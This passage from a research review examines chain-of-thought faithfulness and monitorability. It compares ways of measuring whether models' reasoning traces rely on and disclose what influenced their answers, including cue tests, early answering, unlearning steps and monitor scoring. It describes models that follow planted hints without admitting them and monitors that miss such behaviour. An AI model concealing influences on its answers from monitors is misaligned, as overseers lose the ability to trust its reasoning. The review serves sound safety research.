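Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to think out loud from its need to do so when a task is too hard to do without writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits Emmons and colleagues with showing that this need forces models to reveal their reasoning.

If traces are faithful because the model needs them, the method used to elicit them should matter little. A model that can't total a long list of deliveries without writing has to write the subtotals and use them, whether a prompt, a steering vector or training led it to start writing. If the model can do the sum in its activations, it doesn't need the trace, whichever method produced it. Apparent differences between methods would then come from careless comparisons. For example, a model trained with reinforcement learning and tested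 on competition maths could look more faithful than a chat model tested on trivia, even if the training had no effect on faithfulness.

OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can do more without a trace. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-trace capability of the models fine-tuned from it. Elicitation could still matter, but given this correlation, anyone comparing two methods should start from the same base model.

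None of these writers concludes that elicitation matters little. Korbak and colleagues devote much of their paper to ways training could make traces less informative, such as penalties on length and rewards for acceptable content. Other researchers report findings that fit the conclusion but do not draw it themselves. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to increase faithfulness with examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and edits to activations. All three brought slight gains at best, which they take as a reason to develop new methods. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, found that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text or in unreadable vectors. However, they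 compared forms of reasoning, not ways of eliciting a written trace.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) is evidence against the view. It reports that training directly for monitorability improved it, even in models whose monitorability had not been damaged. The paper leaves open whether such gains last through further training. If they do, models with the same base can write more or less informative traces depending on what their training rewards.

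The argument from necessity also has a gap, because what a model must write to get the answer may not include what an observer wants to know. Suppose a model is given forty deliveries of apples to add up, along with the professor's opinion of the total. It needs to write subtotals, but it can lean towards the professor's number without mentioning it, since that requires no long chain of steps. So necessity implies that the model relies on what it writes, but it implies disclosure only of what the model can't process without writing.

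*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on traces that models demonstrably needed to reach their answers. The paper distinguishes traces needed for the answer from traces needed to process the property that the monitor is looking for. Korbak and colleagues had allowed for such failures, noting that a trace on a hard task may contain only harmless-looking reasoning and that it is unknown whether the most serious harms require long reasoning.

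### Traces that are not reports

The answers so far assume that a trace describes the model's computation, well or badly. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, reject that assumption. They offer, as a speculation, the idea that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$ there may be some extra text $PA$ that makes the model more likely to solve it:

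$$\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T+PA),T)) > \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T),T))$$

Here $\mathrm{LLM}(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and $\mathrm{Sol}(y,T)$ means that $y$ solves $T$. This condition doesn't require the extra text to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that some gibberish strings can override a model's safety training, so text doesn't have to be readable to have a strong effect. On this view, training teaches the model to write text that helps it solve the task, and the text resembles human reasoning because the model was trained on so much human reasoning. They also cite their own maze experiments, in which models trained on traces from the wrong problems still learned to find correct paths.

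One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek-AI noticed in the traces of its R1 models. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that it can't mean this in a model, because the only difference between one run and the next is the added word. This goes too far, because the activations that led the model to write "aha" may already have represented an error in the previous line. That is possible even if only the added word differs between runs, though the word alone doesn't show that it happened.

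Kambhampati and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than their title. They accept that a trace can have a meaning people can read, but think this may be accidental and that users shouldn't depend on it. They also expect outcome-based reinforcement learning to reduce that readability. Both they and OpenAI start from the fact that outcome-based training puts no direct pressure on the content of a trace. OpenAI concludes that nothing teaches the model to hide its reasoning, while Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that nothing keeps the text meaningful. Both could be right if moderate training leaves a model's habits of language intact and much more training changes them.

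In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that traces can affect answers but deny that this is enough to make them faithful. They require a faithful trace to be causally relevant, complete and sound, and they count correct reasoning as part of soundness. By this standard, the trace from the model that overlooked the lunch and answered 29 was unfaithful, although it met Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

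Completeness is the hardest requirement to meet. A transformer asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and calculate the quotient, all in parallel. A step-by-step text can describe at most one of these routes. Barez and colleagues therefore expect a mismatch between text and computation to persist across model sizes and training methods. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from small models and leave open whether better methods could remove the mismatch. They don't require a trace to match every internal operation.

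Parallel computation explains why a trace can't list everything a model does, but not why it would leave out the professor, whom it could mention in four words. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a cue test in which DeepSeek-R1 disclosed its use of hints far more often than DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same reasoning training. So disclosure may vary greatly between methods even if none can produce a complete report.

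Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that omitting a hint makes a trace incomplete, as any short text about a large computation must be, but not unfaithful. In their experiments, many traces that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This suggests that "faithful" covers several properties that can change independently, which is another reason to doubt that the question has a single answer.

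For example, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to write shorter traces mostly made the traces less useful for predicting the models' answers to related questions, but the models still mostly acknowledged what had biased them. Whether the training harmed faithfulness depends on which of these properties one means by faithfulness. On this view, researchers can still compare elicitation methods, but only one property at a time.

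### What each answer predicts

The table gives the predictions for reliance and disclosure. Prompting and steering share a column because none of the arguments distinguishes between them. Some entries are inferences from an argument, not published predictions; OpenAI, for instance, makes no prediction about fine-tuning on examples.

| Answer | Prompting or steering | Fine-tuning on examples or preferences | Outcome-based reinforcement learning |
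|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning helps | Reliance uncertain; disclosure low in chat models | Examples: no prediction. Preferences: disclosure falls | Both rise |
| Later training weakens the link | Both highest in a model with no later training | Both fall | Both fall on the broad version; no clear change on the narrow one |
| Task and base model decide | Reliance high if the task needs written steps; disclosure high only for what needs writing | Same as prompting | Same as prompting |
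| Traces are not reports | Reliance possible; disclosure partial or accidental | Same as prompting | Reliance possible; disclosure may decay |
| "Faithful" names several properties | Reliance and disclosure can differ | They can move in opposite directions | They can move in opposite directions |

The sharpest conflict is over long runs of outcome-based training. If disclosure rises and stays high, that would support OpenAI's argument, but a decline would support Kambhampati and colleagues. For fine-tuning, the main question is whether a model learns to use the steps it imitates or only to write them. Researchers can test this by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes. The argument from necessity depends on whether differences between methods disappear once the models share a base model and the tasks are equally hard. It also depends on whether a model that needs its trace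 to reach the answer will mention influences it could have handled without writing. All these comparisons assume that different tests of the same property rank the methods in the same order. If they don't, which answer appears best supported could depend on the test used.

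## How faithfulness is measured, and where the measures disagree

Researchers can interpret only parts of a model's computation, so no test directly compares a trace with the whole computation. Instead, they change the trace to test whether the answer relies on it, and change the prompt to test whether the trace discloses what influenced the answer. They can also change the model's weights, which tests a property slightly different from both.

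### Cutting the trace short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the reliance tests that much later work builds on. In one, called early answering, a model writes a trace and the experimenters cut it off before the first sentence, after the first, after the second and so on. Each time, they make the model answer immediately. If the answer after one sentence already matches the final answer, the later sentences probably didn't decide it.

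Let $s_n(x)$ be the share of $n$-sentence traces for which the answer after a fraction $x$ of the trace matches the final one, and let $w_n$ be the share of all traces that have $n$ sentences. The score is the area over the curve:

$$\mathrm{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \int_0^1 \big(1 - s_n(x)\big)\,dx$$

Suppose every trace has four sentences, and the share of matching answers is 20% before the first sentence, then 30%, 60%, 100% and 100% after each successive sentence. If the points are joined with straight lines, the area above the line is 0.375. A model whose answer never changed would score 0.

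The 175-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.44 on algebra word problems and 0.02 on easy school science questions. Its second-highest score, 0.26, was on a set of logic questions where writing a trace raised its accuracy by only one percentage point. A model's answers can therefore depend on the trace even when the trace hardly improves accuracy.

In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued the trace from there. In one example, changing 24% to 20% changed the final answer from 7.2%, which was correct, to 4.67%. The eight tasks ranked in almost exactly the same order as in the early answering test. Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with dots and, like Wei and colleagues, found no gain in accuracy over having no trace. Later papers use this replacement to test reliance on the trace. *CASE* (2026), for example, counts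 how often it changes the answer.

Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure and don't treat passing it as proof of faithfulness. A model could settle on an answer early and then describe truthfully how it got there.

To compare models of different sizes they used a cheaper measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. They took a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, object that other things can produce the same result. A weak model that nearly always picks option A will give the same letter in both conditions, whatever its trace contains. They therefore divided the share by a measure of this habit:

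$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\Pr[\,a_0(x) = a_c(x)\,]}{\Pr[\,a_0(x) = a_0(\tilde{x})\,]}$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_c$ are the letters the model chooses without and with a trace, and $\tilde{x}$ is the question with its options shuffled. The corrected score followed accuracy closely ($R^2 = 0.74$, compared with 0.025 before the correction), so more accurate models looked less faithful. Bentham and colleagues advise against using the measure.

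Some of that correlation probably comes from the division. A model that knows the answer to a four-option question will pick it wherever shuffling puts it, so its letter stays the same only about a quarter of the time, and dividing by 0.25 quadruples its score. A model that always picks A has a divisor of 1, so its score doesn't change. The corrected score would therefore rise with accuracy even if traces had no effect on the answers. But the warning holds even without the correlation, because matching answers don't prove that the model didn't use the trace.

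### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, score single steps. For a trace of $n$ sentences with final answer $y$, let $y_{-i}$ be the answer when the model sees every sentence except number $i$, and $y_i$ the answer when it sees only that sentence. Then

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_{-i} \neq y], \qquad \mathrm{Suf} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

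Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that produce the answer on their own. Their combined score is $\mathrm{Nec} \times (1 - \mathrm{Suf})$. Suppose a trace has six sentences, removing either of two sentences changes the answer, and one sentence alone is enough to recover it. The score is then 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. The test doesn't require access to weights, so it also works on commercial models, and it costs a dollar or two per model and task.

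A low necessity score is hard to interpret, though. Suppose a model needed both lines of the trace "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" to get to 9. Deleting the first line leaves the answer in the second. Deleting the second leaves the model with only 3 + 6 to compute, which it can do in one run. Necessity is therefore zero, even though the model used both lines while writing.

Basu and Chakraborty consider a related objection, that a model may have several independent routes to its answer. Two complete routes would be enough to bring necessity to zero, since deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact. They argue that with $k$ routes necessity can be at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% when judging whether film reviews were positive would imply at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But that bound actually implies at most 1,000 routes, so their argument doesn't rule out redundancy.

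The scores also depend on details such as how answers are extracted. In a news-sorting task, the extraction program at first looked for category names in a fixed order and mistook incidental uses of the word "world" for answers. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected it, Claude Opus's accuracy on the task rose from 27% to 86%, and its necessity score fell from 73% to 3.5%.

### Altering the trace and altering the instruction

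A test of reliance is more informative alongside a test of whether the prompt affects the answer by some other path. Bao and colleagues measured both as average treatment effects, the difference that an intervention makes to an average outcome. Let $Z$ be the instruction, $X$ the trace, and $Y$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Writing $do(\cdot)$ for a change that the experimenter imposes,

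$$\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{trace}} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z, do(X)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]$$

$$\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{instruction}} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, do(Z)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$$

They replaced the model's trace with either a correct one or a corrupted copy, with random digits in place of the numbers. Then they held the trace fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 74.2% right with its own traces, 100% with correct traces and 1.8% with corrupted ones. Rewording the instruction left accuracy at 74.2%, and the misleading suggestion left it at 74.6%. They regard this causal chain, in which the instruction affects the answer only through the trace, as ideal. On long additions, corrupting the trace lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, but the misleading suggestion lowered it to 22.8%. There the instruction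 seems to have driven the answer directly, with the trace as a by-product. On other tasks both the trace and the instruction affected the answer, and in principle there could be tasks where neither does.

Bao and colleagues count an effect as present if it passes a significance test, so the result depends partly on the number of questions. A misleading suggestion lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on a logic test with 204 questions and by 1.7 points on another with 600, but only the smaller drop counted as an effect. Answers are also scored only as right or wrong, so when an altered trace moves the model from one wrong answer to another, $Y$ stays at 0 and the change is missed.

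All these tests share a weakness, because the model has to continue from text it would probably never have written. A trace full of random digits may confuse the model and change its answer for reasons unrelated to how it normally uses its trace. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly on two tasks when they inserted long rows of dots, and suspected that such text was too unlike the training data. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, a review reads "very, very slow". Deleting a sentence of the trace that commented on those words made the model MiniMax-M2.5 call the review positive, though the review was still in the prompt. It's very unlikely that the model needed the deleted sentence to recognize the complaint.

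Basu and Chakraborty explicitly assume that the model treats the shortened text as a real trace. They defend this assumption by noting that shuffling the sentences gives consistent results, but shuffled sentences are also unnatural. A better remedy is to insert a mistake and let the model continue from there, as Lanham and colleagues did, because the model then writes most of the later text itself. Another is to swap in a trace that the same model wrote for a slightly different prompt.

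### Unlearning a step from the weights

Edited text can also make reliance look too low, because a model may know the deleted fact anyway and supply it from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore remove the step from the weights. Their procedure starts with a model $\mathcal{M}$ that answers a multiple-choice question and writes a trace. For each sentence $i$ of the trace they train a separate copy, $\mathcal{M}^{(i)*}$, to find that sentence less probable. The training changes only one weight matrix in each layer, of a kind that earlier research had linked to stored facts. Both the original and the copy then answer the question with no trace. The trace passes if unlearning any of its sentences changes the answer:

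$$\mathrm{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i : y \neq y^{(i)*}\big]$$

A graded version scores each sentence by how much probability the original answer loses:

$$\mathrm{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid \mathcal{M}) - p(y \mid \mathcal{M}^{(i)*})$$

The result would mean little if unlearning simply damaged the model, so Tutek and colleagues checked that the sentence had become less probable, that answers to 20 other questions rarely changed (95% to 99.5% stayed the same), and that scores on a general knowledge exam stayed about the same.

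The unlearning test usually passed more traces than the test that inserts a mistake into the text. For Llama 3 8B on hard science questions, unlearning passed 40% of traces and inserting a mistake passed 16%. For Phi-3 on a set of yes-or-no questions, however, unlearning passed 22% and inserting a mistake passed 50%. Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound, since a model may have another way to reach the answer, or the unlearning may miss its target. But the score can also be too high, because a trace passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. If unlearning a sentence changes an unrelated answer about 3% of the time, a five-sentence trace that had nothing to do with the answer would still pass about 14% of the time.

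A more basic limit is that the test applies only to questions the model answers the same way with and without a trace, so it excludes every question where writing the trace changed the answer. It measures whether the model also uses the facts in the trace when it answers directly. A trace can pass without having affected the answer that followed it, so the test does not measure reliance as defined here.

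### The cue test

For disclosure, the experimenter has to know something that influenced the answer, and the simplest way is to plant it. The cue test starts with a question that the model has answered. The experimenter then adds a hint pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B, and runs the model again. If it switches to the suggested option, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the trace admits the hint. Let $S$ be the set of questions on which the model switched, and let $m_q$ be 1 if the trace for question $q$ admits the hint and 0 if it doesn't:

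$$\text{Disclosure} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} m_q$$

Questions on which the model kept its answer drop out, since the hint had no visible effect for the trace to admit. That is reasonable for one model, but it makes comparisons treacherous because every model selects its own set $S$. Here is an invented example, in which arm A is a model before some training and arm B is the same model afterwards:

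| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers the cue changed | 200 | 50 |
| Traces that admit the cue | 80 | 30 |
| Disclosure | 40% | 60% |
| Undisclosed use per 1,000 questions | 120 | 20 |

The disclosure rates, 40% in arm A and 60% in arm B after training, cover different questions because each counts only those on which the model followed the cue. The difference therefore doesn't show that training made the model more likely to disclose the cue. Suppose that arm B's 50 questions are all among arm A's 200, and that arm A's traces disclosed the cue on 30 of those 50 and on 50 of the other 150. Then the disclosure rate on the shared questions is 60% in both arms. In that case, training made the model follow the cue less often, mainly on questions where it would not have disclosed it, but did not increase disclosure on the questions where it still followed the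 cue.

Undisclosed use still fell from 120 to 20, which is good for anyone who relies on the model's answers. Readers can use disclosure to judge how far to trust a trace when a cue has changed the answer, and undisclosed use to judge how often a cue will change an answer without any sign in the trace. A training method can improve either without the other, so a comparison of methods needs the number of switches and both rates, and preferably disclosure on the shared questions too.

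Chance changes in answers make the smaller arm even less reliable. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), adding the neutral words "Please answer this question:" changed 1% to 4% of answers. If 10 answers in each arm would have moved to the suggested option anyway, they make up 5% of arm A's cases but 20% of arm B's, and in those cases the suggestion had no effect for the trace to disclose.

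Measured faithfulness also depends on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. A search for key phrases found disclosure in 74.4% of them, a search backed up by language-model judges in 82.6%, and a stricter judge, which required the hint to have mattered to the reasoning, in 69.7%. The stricter judge's rate was 30.6 points lower than the second classifier's for one model but higher for two others, so the choice of judge can change which model appears to disclose hints more often.

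### Traces that never name the cue

Zaman and Srivastava found that three small models left out the hint in at least 80% of the traces that followed a switch. They argue that such traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, and offer three kinds of evidence.

When traces that did not mention the hint were replaced with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and hint. Unlearning changed the answer for at least half of the Llama 3.2 3B traces it could be applied to. This shows that many of these traces affected the answer. But both tests concern only the steps in the trace, and an answer can depend on those steps even when the trace conceals the hint.

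They also sampled 128 traces per question. If $n$ of them end in the suggested answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ random picks mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's remark, this came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. Zaman and Srivastava infer that single traces are incomplete and that more attempts reveal the hint. However, even an infrequent mention becomes likely over enough attempts. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would also give about 0.9. The result does show that the model can mention the remark, which matters for training it to do so. Someone reading one trace still has a 13% chance of learning about the remark. For hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the options, the small models' curves stayed almost flat.

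Their best evidence comes from swapping traces. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the traces the model wrote for each, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the suggested answer. The hint's effect then has a direct part and a part that runs through the trace:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

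For the second, the model sees the question without the hint, followed by the trace it wrote when the hint was present. When the hint was the professor's remark, these traces made all the small models more likely to give the suggested answer, even though they never mentioned the remark. The invented trace about a separate delivery of apples would also make the suggested answer more likely. Zaman and Srivastava are right that such a trace is part of how the model reached its answer, but this is evidence of high reliance on the trace and doesn't change the cue test's finding of low disclosure.

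They report that their judge also had weaknesses. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but high agreement is easy when most traces contain no mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the results held.

### Scoring what a reader can predict

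An overseer may not care whether a trace is complete, only whether it gives away a particular kind of behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, have a second model, the monitor, read the trace and predict whether the behaviour occurred. They score it by

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Their product, g-mean², is 0 for a monitor that flags everything and 0.25 for one that flips a coin. Unlike the more familiar F1 score, g-mean² does not depend on how common the behaviour is. If both rates are 0.99, g-mean² is 0.98, but F1 drops to about 0.17 when one case in a thousand shows the behaviour. Models misbehave at different rates, so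 a comparison based on F1 could reflect those rates rather than how informative the traces are.

Cue tests need an adjustment, because some answers would have matched the hint anyway. Suppose a model guesses among four options without a hint, and with one follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It gives the suggested answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. No one can tell from a single run whether the hint was responsible. The difference, 60 points, guarantees only that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%, of the matching answers. Guan and colleagues call this share $R_{\text{effect}}$ and give the monitor full marks for flagging at least that many:

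$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{mc}} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{hint, match})}{R_{\text{effect}}}\right)$$

They multiply this by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one from runs without the hint and one from runs where the model had the hint but didn't follow it. The standard is lenient. In the example, the hint actually caused 80/85, or 94%, of the matches, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the matches the hint caused and still get a perfect TPR. Guan and colleagues recommend using questions on which the model rarely gives the suggested answer by chance, because the two percentages are then close.

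Their score depends on the monitor as well as the trace. They point out that a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. They also don't require the trace to be faithful, since a monitor can sometimes predict misbehaviour from text that misdescribes how the model arrived at that misbehaviour. The score also has the selection problem, because it excludes questions on which the hint had no positive effect, and these differ between models.

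### Do the measures agree?

Measures of the effect of the same edit to a trace tend to agree. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored each edit's effect in three ways, and the scores correlated at 0.67 or more. Different kinds of measure agree much less. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared three correlational scores with the change in the answer's probability after an intervention, and found average correlations of roughly 0 to 0.2. A correlational score and an intervention-based one could therefore easily rank two training methods in opposite orders.

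Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean a different property, such as agreement with a reference solution. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares a form of reinforcement learning with a form of preference training. It scores traces by textual entailment, which is whether one text follows logically from another, and by a language-model judge's rating. It concludes that large models trained with reinforcement learning reflect their internal decision process more faithfully. But neither score involves changing anything and checking whether the answer changes, so a model that had memorised the apples puzzle would do well on both if it wrote out the standard steps. The two scores also disagree with each other. As the preference-trained models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the judge's rating rose from 0.134 to 0.576 while the entailment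 score stayed at 0.31.

A disagreement in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* is more instructive. The paper compares Qwen3-8B, which admitted a hint in 89.4% of the cases where it had changed the answer, with a distilled 14-billion-parameter model that did so in 54.3%. One of its measures of necessity is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the model can no longer attend to its trace:

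$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer. The shift was larger for the distilled model, the one that disclosed less. The paper treats this as a fault in the measure and prefers one based on gradients, which put the models in the expected order. Yet the paper itself treats necessity and completeness as independent, so there is no reason to expect necessity and disclosure to rank two models alike. The distilled model may simply have relied more on its trace while revealing less in it, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues found in some distilled models. Choosing a measure of reliance because it matches disclosure would hide exactly such cases. A fairer check would use models whose reliance the experimenters had fixed in advance, for instance by blocking the answer's access to the prompt.

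## Prompting and steering a model whose weights stay fixed

An experimenter can add or remove a prompt or a steering vector without changing the model's weights, so the original model is still a proper control. If the traces then become more faithful, the model can't have learned to write them that way. Researchers have found some gains of this kind, but most are small, and the largest are in disclosure rather than reliance.

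### Demonstrations, fine-tuning and edits side by side

Ley and colleagues were probably the first to compare demonstrations in the prompt, fine-tuning and edits to activations in one study as ways to raise faithfulness. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on AQuA (algebra), LogiQA (deduction) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They scored each trace with a version of early answering, which tracks how much probability the model gives its final answer as it sees more of the trace. This score measures reliance but not disclosure.

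They had each model write traces for training questions. The model either wrote one trace per question, always picking the most probable token, or wrote ten varied traces, of which they kept the highest-scoring. They then chose examples at random or took those with the highest scores. Repeating all four combinations with only correctly answered questions gave eight sets of examples. They put a few examples from a set before each test question, or fine-tuned the model on the set, though API errors prevented them from testing a fine-tuned GPT-4. For comparison, they also used questions with answers but no reasoning.

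The table gives the scores, with the range across the eight sets where the examples contained traces:

| Model | Method | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | "Think step by step" only | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| | Demonstrations, bare answers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| | Demonstrations, traces | 0.48–0.52 | 0.21–0.28 | 0.04–0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | "Think step by step" only | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
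| | Demonstrations, bare answers | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| | Demonstrations, traces | 0.64–0.67 | 0.40–0.47 | 0.30–0.34 |
| | Fine-tuning, bare answers | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| | Fine-tuning, traces | 0.60–0.66 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.29–0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | "Think step by step" only | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| | Demonstrations, bare answers | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | Demonstrations, traces | 0.62–0.65 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.21–0.25 |
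| | Fine-tuning, bare answers | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| | Fine-tuning, traces | 0.57–0.67 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.24–0.31 |

Compared with no examples, examples with reasoning traces produced a statistically significant gain in faithfulness in 12 of 72 tests. Compared with examples that gave only answers, they produced three significant gains and two significant losses, about what chance alone would produce, so the reasoning in the examples seems to have added very little. Ley and colleagues conclude that the most faithful examples helped more than random ones, but when the model wrote a single trace per question, this held in only three of nine combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy could also fall when faithfulness rose. GPT-4's best faithfulness score on TruthfulQA, 0.11, came with a drop in accuracy from 90% to 82%.

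The largest gain from traces came from fine-tuning, which raised GPT-3.5's score on LogiQA from 0.40 to 0.51. But training on unselected traces raised it to 0.49, and no set of traces brought a significant gain on AQuA. For Llama on LogiQA, training on answers without reasoning raised the score to 0.65, far more than any set of traces did. This training is very unlikely to have taught Llama to use its reasoning. It may instead have changed the answers Llama gives before it reasons, which would widen the gap between its first and final answers and so raise the score.

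The third method, activation editing, works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For every head, Ley and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activations on a question whether the trace will score above the median. They then edited the 2, 4 or 8 heads with the best probes:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

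The first term is the head's ordinary output. The vector $\theta$ holds the probe's weights and points from low-scoring towards high-scoring questions, $\sigma$ scales it to the usual spread of activations in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In tests on Llama at three strengths, no setting improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both AQuA and TruthfulQA, and the best heads and strengths differed between the two datasets.

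One possible reason is that the probes detected something other than faithfulness. A question the model can't answer directly tends to get a high early-answering score, so a probe could do well by detecting hard questions. Steering the model's activations towards those it has on hard questions wouldn't necessarily make it use its written reasoning. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports more generally that a probe can work reliably and across domains although steering can't correct what it detects. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested several ways of steering models towards correct reasoning on an artificial task and found no consistent improvement.

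Since 2024, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks has become common. Ley and colleagues tested chat models from before this change. Researchers can now also test single sentences of a trace, and several have tried to raise disclosure instead of reliance.

### Rewording the prompt

An older approach restricts the information available to the model at each step, rather than asking it for a more honest account. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had models split a question into subquestions and, in one version, answer each in a separate context. For the apples problem, a fresh copy of the model might be asked how many apples remain if a cafeteria has 23 and uses 20. That copy is not given the remark that a professor thinks the answer is 29, so the remark can affect only how the model splits the question and combines the results. A 2024 funding proposal, Manifund's *mechanistic interpretability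 research for unfaithful chain of thought 1 month*, lists this among the work that reduced unfaithfulness.

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether a prompt could make a model's reasoning more faithful. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether 100 film reviews were positive, and told it to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. Necessity, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% under the standard prompt. They argue that the model wrote about the importance of its steps without making them important, and that faithfulness "cannot be prompted into existence".

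One model and one easy task are limited evidence for that conclusion. Necessity is also a share of sentences, so it doesn't reflect the change in trace length. The traces grew from 12.3 steps to 17.6, and the number of necessary sentences per trace rose from about 1.7 to about 2.7. Sufficiency, the share of sentences that are enough on their own, fell from 96% to 89%. The combined score would therefore have roughly tripled, but only from about 0.006 to 0.017 on a scale that runs to 1, so the model still depended very little on any one sentence.

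A second prompt asked the model to "break down the key sentiment indicators one by one". Necessity rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Necessity may have risen only because the model was less sure of its answers, since deleting a sentence more easily changes an uncertain answer. The two baselines, 14.1% and 11.9%, differ by 2.2 points even though they came from the same model and task under the standard prompt, so a difference of 1.3 points between prompts is weak evidence of an effect.

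### Moving the cue

Disclosure can change a great deal when only the cue's position changes and the weights and the cue's wording stay the same. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has a cue suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. The study tested whether the model tailors its answer to the user and, if so, whether its trace records the decision.

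The information could be a short summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browser history, from which the model had to infer them. The same text could appear in the user's message or in a tool return, which is the output a model receives when it calls a program to look something up.

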